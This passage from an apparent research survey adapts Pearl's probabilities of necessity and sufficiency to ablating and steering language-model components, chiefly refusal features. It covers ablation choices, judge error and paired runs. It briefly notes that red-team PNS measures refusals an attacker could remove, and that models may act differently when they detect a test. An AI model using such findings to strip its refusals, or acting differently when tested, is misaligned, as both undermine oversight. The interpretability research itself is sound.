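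LEWIS has to estimate its scores from past records because it can't observe the same applicant with both values of an attribute. It can do so exactly if the decision is monotone in the attribute and the records include enough other variables to remove confounding. The necessity and sufficiency score is then the average effect, adjusted for those variables. To test what happens when monotonicity fails, Galhotra and colleagues simulated credit data in which a higher age sometimes counted against an applicant. They measured the violation as the share of successful applicants with the lower value who would have failed with the higher one. The scores stayed within 5% of the truth as long as this share was below 0.25. If we apply the same measure to the invented mixtures of prompts, and assume that the component's activity is unrelated to how a prompt responds, the violation is 0.5 in mixture B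 and 1 in mixture C. Both exceed 0.25, so the simulation gives no evidence that the scores would be accurate for components like those.

On real German credit data, a good credit history and a healthy current account had nearly perfect sufficiency scores, while necessity scores were low. Galhotra and colleagues explain that several attributes favour approval, so worsening one of them rarely changes the decision. We expect the same pattern in a language model with several refusal features, any one of which is enough to cause a refusal.

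For an attribute with many values, LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of values. Doing the same with steering strengths would be risky, because it would mean publishing the most favourable pair.

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, also intervene outside the model, and their outcome lies outside it too. They want to train short numerical summaries of images, called representations, that capture a dog's face and not the grass behind it. Adding grass to a photograph without a dog does not make people label it "dog", so grass has a low PS. The combination "dog's face and four legs" has a low PN, because the label survives the removal of a leg. For a representation Z with value *z* and an image with label *y*, they define:

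PNS = P(Y_{Z = z} = y and Y_{Z ≠ z} ≠ y)

"Z ≠ z" covers every other value of the representation, weighted by how common each one is. The intervention changes the pixels while holding the image's overall design fixed, and Y is the label a human annotator would give. A high PNS therefore describes how people label pictures, and a trained network might still not use the property.

Like Galhotra and colleagues, they estimate PNS using its lower limit, which is the difference between two rates. They first have to recover the hidden design from the pixels. In a simulation of 1,000 images with five strongly correlated pixels each, the remaining variance in the design was below 0.01 for every image. They accepted this as close enough and call the threshold subjective. A researcher who can set a model's activations directly doesn't need this recovery step.

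Wang and Jordan score a whole data set by multiplying the PNS of every point. With a PNS of 0.9 at each of 100 points, the product is about 0.00003. This product may be a reasonable training target, but it can't be read as a share of cases. Their conditional version is more useful for interpretability. It measures the effect of one dimension of the representation while holding the others fixed. If the second dimension is a slightly noisy copy of the first, the two together have a high PNS, but the second has a low PNS given the first. A similar test could show whether two nearly identical features from a sparse autoencoder are both needed.

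### A lower bound and a product

PNS is a joint probability over both potential outcomes of the same case. Two further methods replace it with a quantity that requires only the separate rate of each outcome.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, work with models whose input is a set of linked items, such as the members of a chat group and their social ties. An explanation ξ is a subset of the links and of the items' attributes. If the model classifies a group as "sport lovers", the ideal explanation includes all the sport lovers and none of the members who only like snacks. Writing ŷ for the model's prediction and ξᶜ for any input that lacks the explanation, they search for the subset that maximises a lower bound on PNS:

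max(0, P(Y_ξᶜ ≠ ŷ) + P(Y_ξ = ŷ) − 1)

Since P(Y_ξᶜ ≠ ŷ) is 1 − P(Y_ξᶜ = ŷ), the bound is the average effect, with negative values set to zero. A researcher who knows the average effect of ablating a component already has the bound.

Cai and colleagues use the lower bound because a high bound guarantees a high PNS even if monotonicity fails, as it may for some candidate explanations. But the PNS can be high even when the bound is low, so the search can choose the wrong candidate. Suppose one candidate has rates of 60% and 30% and a true PNS of 0.60, as in mixture C, while another has rates of 50% and 10% and a true PNS of 0.40. The bounds are 0.30 and 0.40, so the search picks the second.

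Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region A of the input space and a region B of the output space such that the output falls in B when, and only when, the input is in A. They draw one random input from inside A and another, independently, from outside it. Because the draws are independent, the joint probability becomes a product:

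PNS(A, B) = P(output in B given input in A) × P(output outside B given input outside A)

If A is the set of prompts that activate the feature from the start of this discussion, this is 30/40 × 50/60, or about 0.63.

Chen and colleagues point out that a researcher can run a trained model on any input, so there is no unknown counterfactual to identify, and the only remaining error comes from using a finite sample.

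The product form loses some of this advantage because it compares two unrelated inputs. It gives the correct PNS only if the two potential outcomes are independent across cases. With refusal rates of 60% and 30%, it gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for all three mixtures, whose true PNS values are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. If a component has no effect on any prompt and the model refuses half of them, the product is 0.25, although the true PNS is 0.

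This affects how we read the published results. Chen and colleagues compared their method with 17 others, including LENS, LEWIS and the graph method. The table below shows the results for a network that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, with B set to outputs of at least 0.8. We calculated the third and fifth columns by subtraction from the published scores.

| Method | Output in B, input in A | Output in B, input outside A | Published PNS | Difference between the rates |
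|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Graph method | 0.550 | 0.512 | 0.268 | 0.038 |
| LEWIS | 0.746 | 0.326 | 0.503 | 0.420 |
| Chen and colleagues' own | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

The region derived from LENS made no difference to the output, yet its PNS is 0.250. This is little evidence about LENS itself, because LENS returns input variables, not regions, and Chen and colleagues had to turn those variables into a box around their typical values. They also trained their own method to maximise the score they used for the comparison, and it came first on all four real data sets, with PNS between 0.750 and 0.988.

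For training, Chen and colleagues use a refined formula that fixes much of the problem. It selects some input variables, treats the rest as background, computes the product separately for each background and averages the results. Suppose it selects a single variable with two values, on and off, and the model is deterministic. Each background then gives one run with the variable on and one with it off, so each factor is 0 or 1 and the average is exactly the share of "only with it" cases. With a component in place of the variable and prompts in place of the backgrounds, this means running every prompt twice, once with the component and once without it. Chen and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic models, which excludes a language model that samples its words at random.

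### Replacing a step of written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use PNS to decide which steps to delete. Let S be the full chain and S′ the same chain with one step replaced and everything after it rewritten. The PNS of the step is the probability that S leads to the correct answer and S′ does not. Their procedure is:

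1. Run the full chain. If the answer is wrong, score its sufficiency as 0 and stop. If it is right, score it as 1 and continue.
2. Keep everything before the step under test and have a model write a different step in its place.
3. Have the model continue from the new step to an answer, several times over. The new text must differ in meaning from the text it replaces.
4. Have a validation model score each rewritten chain. The step's PNS is one minus the average score.
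5. Keep the step if its PNS is above a chosen threshold, delete it otherwise, and move on to the next.

Yu and colleagues tried three ways to write the replacement. They let the model continue from the preceding steps, instructed it to avoid the original step's meaning, or had a separate model write the replacement.

The "one minus" in the fourth step comes from a short derivation. The runs in which S succeeds divide into those where S′ fails and those where S′ also succeeds:

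P(S succeeds) = PNS + P(S and S′ both succeed)

If the full chain always succeeds, the left side is 1, and the last term is just the success rate of S′. Therefore:

PNS = 1 − P(S′ succeeds)

If seven of ten rewritten chains still reach the right answer, the step has a PNS of 0.3. Yu and colleagues present this result as not assuming monotonicity, but their premise that the full chain never fails implies monotonicity, because it rules out any case in which only the altered chain succeeds.

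The premise is weak because the procedure scores sufficiency as 0 or 1, when it may be something in between. Suppose the full chain leads to the right answer 70% of the time and the altered chain 50% of the time. A single successful run would set sufficiency to 1, and the formula would give a PNS of 0.5, which is the upper limit of the Tian–Pearl range for these rates (0.2 to 0.5). The formula can overstate PNS in this way but never understate it. The error may be small for arithmetic, where the last step of a chain often contains the answer.

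The validation model judges whether the rewritten chain is coherent as well as whether its answer is right, so a rewritten chain that reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning can still raise the step's PNS. Also, although the formal definition requires an incorrect replacement, the model that writes the replacement may produce a valid alternative step. A low PNS then shows that the model can find another route to the answer, but the original step may still have contributed to the answer in the original run.

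The deletions made the chains much shorter in most cases, although Qwen's chains for competition problems stayed almost the same length. The table shows results for two set-ups, with length in words. In the first, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote both the chains and the replacements. In the second, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the replacements.

| Problems | Qwen: length | Qwen: accuracy | DeepSeek: length | DeepSeek: accuracy |
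|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8k (school arithmetic) | 114 → 27 | 90.0% → 97.0% | 452 → 135 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday inference) | 109 → 90 | 69.7% → 74.5% | 368 → 168 | 87.1% → 94.9% |
| MATH-500 (intermediate mathematics) | 282 → 169 | 82.6% → 87.4% | 829 → 215 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 531 → 523 | 16.7% → 23.3% | 3,053 → 1,639 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

The gains in accuracy should be read with some caution, because the procedure is given the correct answer. A fairer test is whether the shortened chains help a model answer questions when it isn't given the answers. When Yu and colleagues put these chains in the prompt as examples, DeepSeek-V3 used 52 words per GSM-8k problem, compared with 157 with ordinary examples, and its accuracy rose from 97.6% to 99.9%. On MATH-500, Qwen's answers became shorter, but its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%.

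They also trained small models on 1,229 shortened chains, which they had checked by hand. One of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 76.4% to 78.2% on MATH-500 while its answers shrank from 1,442 words to 912. Training it on the full-length versions of the same chains gave 81.6% but did not shorten its answers. Using PNS, they found many steps that a model could do without, but some of the deleted text was apparently still useful for learning.

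### Which versions carry over to a component

Five of these methods change a model's inputs, or the people and pictures those inputs represent, and Yu and colleagues' method changes text the model has written. None of them changes an internal component, although other researchers have tested internal concept components one example at a time.

The formulas of LEWIS apply most directly to a neural network. The network takes the place of the causal diagram, and because a researcher can rerun it, the scores don't have to be estimated from past records. The researcher can then compute PNS by counting prompts, using the background version of Chen and colleagues' formula. Their product of two rates can also be applied, but it would give a positive score to a component that does nothing. Cai and colleagues' bound would apply to any set of attention heads or features, and would give the average effect.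 Wang and Jordan's conditional version would also work if the model's own output replaced the annotator's label.

LENS can take a feature's activity as a factor, but without an intervention it measures only how well the feature predicts the behaviour. The method for reasoning steps cannot locate a component, because rewriting a sentence changes many activations at once. It does regenerate everything after the change, much as later layers in an ablation recompute their outputs from the altered activations.

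Pearl's form is the right one for the claim that a component causes a model's refusals. PN applies to refusals that have already happened, and PS to prompts that the model currently answers.

| Version | Quantity | Conditioning event | Counterfactual? | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | P(y given c) and P(c given y) | The factor is present; the outcome is present | No | Would this feature make a good detector of the behaviour? |
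| Galhotra and colleagues | PN, PS and PNS within a subgroup | Cause and effect both present (PN); both absent (PS); the subgroup alone (PNS) | Yes | Would this refusal have occurred without the component? |
| Wang and Jordan | PNS of one dimension with the others held fixed | None beyond the fixed dimensions | Yes, though they compute a lower bound | Does this feature add anything to the others? |
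| Cai and colleagues | Lower bound on PNS | None beyond the input under study | The definition is; the bound needs only two rates | Which set of parts has the largest average effect? |
| Chen and colleagues | Product of two rates | Input inside the region; input outside it | No, unless both runs share a background | On which inputs, and only those, does the behaviour occur? |
| Yu and colleagues | One minus the success rate after replacing a step | The full chain gave the correct answer | Yes, if the full chain always succeeds | Can the model reach the answer without this step? |

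## Specifying the prompts, the intervention and the outcome

To use Pearl's definitions, a researcher must first specify what counts as having the cause, what removing it means, what counts as the effect, and which cases belong to the population. Most of this is obvious in a drug trial, but for a component of a language model the researcher has to decide all of it, and each decision can change PN, PS or PNS a good deal.

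### When a component counts as active

A feature from a sparse autoencoder is exactly zero on most tokens, so "active" can mean "above zero". The refusal direction has some value on every token, so the researcher has to pick a threshold. They also need a rule for using the values on many tokens to label each prompt active or inactive. Taking the highest value makes long prompts count as active more often because they have more tokens. Taking the value at the last token before the reply avoids this but misses features that were active only on earlier tokens.

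Suppose a refusal feature is strongly active on 20 of 100 prompts and weakly active on another 20. The model refuses all 20 prompts in the strong group, and setting the feature to zero removes 18 of those refusals. It refuses 10 in the weak group, and the same ablation removes 2. With the same model and ablation, PN is 20/30, or 0.67, if both groups count as active, and 18/20, or 0.90, if only the strong group does.

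The higher threshold also creates a contradiction, because the weak group counts as inactive under it, yet setting the feature to its "inactive" value of zero still changes the outcome for two of those prompts. The threshold and the replacement value therefore have to be consistent with each other.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes four measurements of individual units that failed because of badly placed cut-offs. One cut-off was at the midpoint of the units' nominal range, although the units operated only in its lowest seventh. Another measurement discarded the top 1% of each unit's responses as outliers, which removed a selective unit's entire signal. Oskin advises plotting the distribution before choosing a cut-off. Reporting PN at a second threshold would also show readers how much the result depends on that choice.

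Medical researchers face the same problem when they split a continuous quantity into two categories. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a rehabilitation trial that classified patients' physical activity as low or high. The analysis has to assume that every way of reaching a given level affects leg function equally, which is at best approximately true, according to the article.

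Some components are never inactive. In one of Oskin's models, four attention channels produced outputs between 115 and 143 in size at every position, with a spread of only 0.002. PS is then undefined because there are no inactive cases to condition on, and PNS equals PN times the refusal rate. Epidemiologists call the condition that fails here positivity, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines as every exposure value being possible for each individual. PS is also undefined if the feature is active on every prompt in a badly chosen set, even if it is usually inactive elsewhere.

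The model may also still represent a concept when the feature for it is inactive. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that a dictionary can split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature can take over part of a general one. A "harmful request" feature might be zero on questions about explosives because an "explosives" feature already carries that information.

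### The value that replaces the component

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two methods should agree when the average is close to zero. This fits the results of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which compares the drops in grammatical accuracy under both methods. The drops correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999 in most models, whose average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not.

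The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads lowered a Llama model's score on school mathematics by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between data samples. In other cases the choice changes the conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits work better on the band of inputs from which they were extracted. The circuits had a small, statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model when the replacement values came from other inputs. The advantage was not significant in any model when the values were averages, and it reversed in two models when they were zeros.

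An average also depends on which prompts it is taken over. If a researcher averages the refusal direction over harmful prompts and inserts the result into another harmful prompt, the feature stays about as active as it was, so the model keeps refusing and PN is near zero. An average over harmless prompts would remove the signal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example from a small model with a known design, in which one connection carries only information about word position. The connection is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling, because the substitute input has the same word positions as the original.

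Any replacement can have two effects at once, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information about the input that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing gives those layers information that is false or inconsistent with the other activations. Li and Janson look for the constant value that does the least damage and treat any further damage from other methods as spoofing. On a task about completing sentences with the right name, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from these usual methods was therefore spoofing, and a PN based on them would count changes caused by spoofing as evidence of necessity.

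The best constant would be a poor choice for a set of only refused prompts, though, because the value that best preserves the model's behaviour on such a set is one that keeps it refusing. Including prompts that the model answers would reduce this problem.

A control can detect general damage from an ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same size and type. Most of the circuits passed this test. But when the circuits were made of whole attention heads and blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. For refusal, the equivalent checks are to compute PN for random components and to read a sample of the altered replies, because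 an ablation can stop a refusal by turning the reply into nonsense rather than an answer.

### The consistency condition

A researcher can test consistency directly by recording a component's value, writing it back and confirming that the output stays the same.

An intervention through a sparse autoencoder can fail even this test. The decoder rebuilds the activation imperfectly, so replacing the original with the rebuilt version may change the output before anyone has edited a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy. If *h* is the activation, *D* the decoder's dictionary, and *z* and *z*′ the feature weights before and after the edit, the researcher adds only the difference:

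h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

When z′ equals z, this returns h exactly.

Steering breaks consistency in another way. Adding a direction *r* of length one at strength α moves every prompt by the same amount, including those on which the feature is already active. If its natural active value is about 10 and α is 20, those prompts end up at 30, which may never occur naturally. To stay closer to the definition, a researcher can set the feature to a natural active value *c*:

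h′ = h − (h · r)r + c r

A prompt already at *c* stays as it is, and the rest move to a level that the model does reach by itself.

Simple arithmetic can expose the violation. In the earlier worked example, the feature is active on 40 of 100 prompts, of which the model refuses 30 and answers 10. If only being active matters, forcing the feature on must leave those 10 answers unchanged, so P(y_x) can't exceed 0.90. If strong steering makes the model refuse 98 of the 100 prompts, at least 8 of those 10 answers have changed even though the feature was already active. Putting 0.98 into the formula for PS under monotonicity gives (0.98 − 0.40)/0.50 = 1.16, which is impossible for a probability. At lower steering strengths, the result may stay below 1 and still be wrong.

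Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. They also show that ordinary patching can produce unnatural states. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

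Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell when this has happened. They planted extra pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions relied on them. Checking how far the altered activation lay from its natural neighbours didn't help, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better test is to confine the later neurons to their natural ranges and check whether the answer stays the same. This scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within range.

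How often this happens in unmodified models seems to depend on how the researcher found the direction. Liu and Chen saw signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they saw signs of it in about 30% of successful interventions on one grammar task, using a direction they had trained to change the answer while keeping it out of the model's main signal. A PS based on a direction optimised to produce the behaviour therefore deserves more suspicion than one based on a simple difference of averages.

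Pearl argues in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals, and that researchers should represent a treatment's side effects in the causal model. For steering, this suggests treating "steered at strength 20" as a separate cause from "feature active". The PS of "steered at strength 20" would measure how often steering creates a refusal, without implying that the feature does the same when it becomes active naturally.

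### Thresholds and judges for the outcome

PN and PS require a yes-or-no outcome, so a researcher who measures a margin between refusing and complying has to choose a threshold. Suppose the model refuses when the margin is above zero, and ablating a component lowers the margin from 1 to -2 on one prompt and from 8 to 5 on another. Only the first refusal disappears, although the component contributed equally to both margins. Recording the margins alongside the yes-or-no outcomes would show this.

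More often, another language model reads the reply and judges whether it is a refusal. Suppose the judge errs on 5% of transcripts, independently each time, and the component has a true PN of 0. A researcher starts with refusals that people have confirmed and ablates the component. Every altered run is still a refusal, but the judge calls 5% of them answers, so PN appears to be 0.05. With an error rate *e* in both directions:

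Measured PN = e + (1 − 2e) × true PN

A true PN of 0.95 would therefore appear as 0.905. If the judge always gives the same text the same verdict, the 5% error rate applies only where ablation changes the wording, because errors on unchanged text cancel.

The error is far larger if the behaviour is rare and nobody confirms the original verdicts. Suppose the component is active in 10,000 runs, 100 of which really show the behaviour. The judge correctly flags 95 of those and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. The component has no effect on the behaviour, so the altered runs show it as often as before. When the judge reads the altered versions of the flagged runs, it clears about 5 of the 95 and 470 of the 495. It therefore clears 475 of the 590 flagged runs, which gives an apparent PN of 0.81 for a component whose true PN is 0. Having people check the flagged runs before ablating anything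 would remove most of this error.

There is a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives as:

True rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. In the first example, the correction gives (0.05 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 0, which is the correct value. The correction cannot help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a batch from a system that handles customers' transactions, and concludes that a rate near zero from a judge with low sensitivity is weak evidence of the true rate.

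Researchers should also measure the judge's errors separately for intact and altered runs. Ablation can make replies vague or garbled, and a judge that is accurate on normal text may misclassify them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the same problem in comparisons between two models. The correction for judge errors divides by a number that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one judge of biology answers, this number was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler found that applying one model's correction to both could make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

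### One component, two sets of prompts

Suppose a refusal feature has a PN of 0.95 and a PS of 0.30, and a developer tests it on ordinary traffic and on a red-team set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies. The identity linking PN, PS and PNS then gives a different PNS for each set.

| | Ordinary traffic | Red-team set |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active, model refuses | 2% | 70% |
| Feature inactive, model answers | 97% | 20% |
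| Part of PNS from PN | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| Part of PNS from PS | 0.97 × 0.30 = 0.291 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060 |
| **PNS** | **0.31** | **0.725** |

The component is identical in both columns, so someone who wants PNS to describe the component itself will see its dependence on the prompts as a flaw. Readers also can't compare PNS figures from two papers that use different prompts. A researcher could raise PNS to 0.95 by keeping only the prompts where the feature is active and the model refuses. The average effect depends on the prompts too, so switching to it would not solve the problem.

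This dependence is useful to someone deciding what to do with a model. In ordinary traffic, 94% of the PNS comes from prompts that the model now answers but would refuse if the feature came on, so the 0.31 mostly reflects the risk of needless refusals. In the red-team set, 92% comes from refusals that would disappear without the feature, so the 0.725 mostly reflects refusals that an attacker could remove. We think it is best to publish PN and PS along with the shares that weight them. A reader who expects shares of 10% and 85% can then calculate a PNS of 0.35 without running the model.

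That calculation assumes PN and PS stay the same on the new prompts, but they may not. A PN of 0.95 could be an average of 1.0 on blunt requests and 0.5 on disguised ones, so a set with more disguised requests would have a lower PN. Models may also behave differently when they detect that a prompt is a test. Mueller recommends using more diverse data to find causal dependencies, then checking them on held-out sets that differ in controlled ways. For refusal, that would mean reporting PN separately for each type of request.

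### Undisclosed assumptions and a reporting template

Interpretability papers rarely state choices like these as assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers, including several of the best known. None had a section listing its identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the data to support a causal claim, though six discussed some of them. None ran a test that could have refuted such an assumption, though three included a partial check. Eight relied wholly or partly on a performance score, such as the size of an ablation effect, without explaining why that score would identify a cause.

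The audit shows that the gap exists in prominent work but not how common it is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders also recorded no dedicated section. But they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. They also agreed only weakly on what counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how strictly they resolved the coders' disagreements.

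Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching does not activate a dormant one, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. A claim about PN does not require the first assumption, because a refusal can depend on a component that is only part of the mechanism. It does require the other two. The second can fail when there are pathways like those Liu and Chen planted, and the third can fail when the judge makes errors.

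They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress-test each core assumption, and explain what would change if it failed. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. Boilerplate is harder to write when numbers are required, so the template below includes them in applying the proposal to PN, PS and PNS. Its entries are invented for the red-team example.

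| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which probability, and whether it concerns the natural component or the intervention | PN, PS and PNS of a refusal feature at natural values |
| Cause | Layer, token position and threshold | Layer 14, last token of the prompt, above 4.0 |
| Values inserted | The "off" and "on" values and the prompts they come from | Off: mean over harmless prompts. On: median over prompts where the feature is active |
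| Consistency check | Outputs that change when the recorded value is written back | 0 of 1,000 |
| Outcome | Rule or judge, with its errors on intact and altered runs | Judge errs on 4% of intact and 9% of altered replies, from 200 hand labels each |
| Prompts | Source, number and all four combinations of cause and outcome | 1,000 red-team prompts: 700 active and refused, 60 active and answered, 40 inactive and refused, 200 inactive and answered |
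| Result | PN, PS and PNS, with the counts | 665/700 = 0.95; 60/200 = 0.30; 725/1,000 = 0.725 |
| Sensitivity | The result under another threshold, replacement value or set of prompts | PN is 0.88 with zero ablation |
| Weakest assumption | What finding would count against it | Refusals that return when later neurons are confined to their natural ranges |

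## Estimating the probabilities from paired runs, published rates and logs

The available data determine how precisely a researcher can estimate PN, PS and PNS. Someone with the model's weights and the prompts can run each prompt with and without the component and count the results. Someone reading a paper often has only the refusal rates with and without the component, which give a range for each probability. A company may have logs of past conversations that it can't repeat, and results from a separate experiment. We still assume that the model always gives the same output to the same input, and discuss randomly sampled outputs later.

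### Counting with paired runs

By the consistency rule, setting a component to the state it is already in changes nothing. An ordinary run therefore already supplies one of a prompt's two potential outcomes, and the researcher needs only one more run:

1. Run each prompt without altering anything. Record whether the component is active and whether the model refuses. Repeat some of these runs to confirm that the output is identical.
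2. If the component was active, run the prompt again with it switched off. If it was inactive, run the prompt again with it switched on. Let all later layers recompute.
3. Sort the prompts into four groups by what happened in the ordinary run, and count how many in each group changed outcome.

The researcher should choose the replacement value before starting. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, using replacement values from 15 other prompts, and found that the effect varied substantially with the value used. If the researcher draws the value at random each time, a prompt no longer has a single outcome "without the component".

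The table applies the procedure to the 1,000 red-team prompts from the reporting template. The counts are invented.

| Ordinary run | Prompts | Second run | Outcome changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, refuses | 700 | Off | 665 | PN = 665/700 = 0.95 |
| Active, answers | 60 | Off | 3 | Refuses only without the component |
| Inactive, refuses | 40 | On | 1 | Refuses only without the component |
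| Inactive, answers | 200 | On | 60 | PS = 60/200 = 0.30 |

PNS is (665 + 60)/1,000 = 0.725. These are direct counts, so the researcher doesn't need the Tian–Pearl bounds.

The two middle rows test monotonicity, the assumption that the component never prevents a refusal. The assumption fails on four prompts, so the average effect (0.721) is slightly below the PNS. A researcher who wants only PN and PS could skip these 100 reruns, but could not then test the assumption. If none of the 100 prompts had changed, monotonicity would hold for this set, although up to about 3% of similar prompts could still violate it (at 95% confidence).

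Medical researchers can't run this test. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists quantities that would help to narrow a causal estimate in a study of physical activity and diabetes. According to the paper, no trial can measure the share of people who respond in the "wrong" direction, and researchers can only assume it is zero. For a language model, researchers can measure that share by counting the prompts on which the model responds in the wrong direction.

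Researchers already compare runs in this way. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes two runs of a vision-language model that is asked to name the capital of the country whose flag it is shown. In the second run, the researchers replace the model's internal representation of Canada with that of Australia and check whether the answer changes from "Ottawa" to "Canberra".

### The dispute over checking counterfactuals

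Paired runs appear to show how the same case turns out both with and without an intervention, which the theory of causal inference treats as unobservable. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) hold in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that experiments cannot determine PNS without a further assumption such as monotonicity, because the same person cannot be both treated and untreated.

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) prove that nobody can sample both potential outcomes of one unit together. They derive this limit from the more basic assumption that a unit (such as a patient) can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. Even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance in the meantime, so a second trial would in effect be on a different patient.

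Joshi and colleagues are similarly cautious about language models, and write that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They define necessity for a particular input, much as we do, but want a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. They leave open when activation patching gives the same result as a true counterfactual.

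McGrath and colleagues take the opposite view and treat the network's own computation as the causal model, with the prompt as its only outside input. The prompt then determines every activation and output, and researchers know the causal model "with complete certainty", down to individual parameters. They define the total effect of an ablation on a prompt as the ablated output minus the intact output. A paired run measures this difference. Mueller also describes neural networks as complete causal graphs that fully explain how an input becomes an output.

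Part of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "counterfactual". Mueller uses it for any activation that a component would not naturally have on a given input, so every ablation counts, even if the researcher reports only an average over many prompts. Pearl, like Joshi and colleagues, uses it for a question about one case that has already happened, with all outside factors unchanged, and PN is counterfactual in this sense.

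To answer such a question about a refusal, a researcher has to hold fixed the weights, the prompt and any source of randomness. The researcher already has the weights and the prompt, whereas someone applying Pearl's method in medicine has to infer the patient's unseen characteristics from what happened. The layers after the component should be left free to respond to the change, because the question is whether the model would still have refused once the rest of the network had responded. Freezing the other components at their original values would instead measure the component's own contribution to the output, which McGrath and colleagues call the direct effect.

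Raghavan and Bareinboim also assume that a system can't go through the same mechanism twice, but a stored model can. Unlike the patient, it keeps nothing from the previous run unless a developer has given it a memory, so a researcher can restore the exact starting conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim don't discuss this case, but their proof doesn't apply to it.

We therefore think a paired run does verify the claim that a model would not have refused a given prompt if a given feature had been set to a given value. Joshi and colleagues seem to allow this in their refusal example. They accept that a counterfactual result can show that an intervention would have caused a refusal in one run, but not that it would do so on other inputs. A PN extends the claim only to the population from which the researcher drew the prompts.

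Their objection is much stronger against a claim about concepts, for example that the model would not have refused if it had not recognised the request as harmful. The feature may carry only part of that recognition, or it may carry something else as well. To test the claim, a researcher would need to know which activations make up the recognition and what should remain when it is removed. Geiger and colleagues draw the same distinction. They hold that researchers already have a complete causal description of a network at the level of its numbers, and that the difficulty is finding a faithful account in terms people can understand. McGrath and colleagues also concede that the right unit of analysis is unclear.

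Joshi and colleagues raise another question that matters for safety, whether an output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. A developer who steers a chat model and keeps the prompts can answer this by rerunning them without steering. But if the model was an agent that read live web pages, the pages may have changed since, so the rerun may differ from the original in more than the steering.

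### Working from two published rates

Suppose a paper reports only that a model refuses 60% of prompts when intact and 40% when a component is ablated. If we count the intact model as having the component on every prompt, then P(y_x) is 0.60 and P(y_x′) is 0.40. The simple bounds give:

0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 ≤ PNS ≤ 0.60

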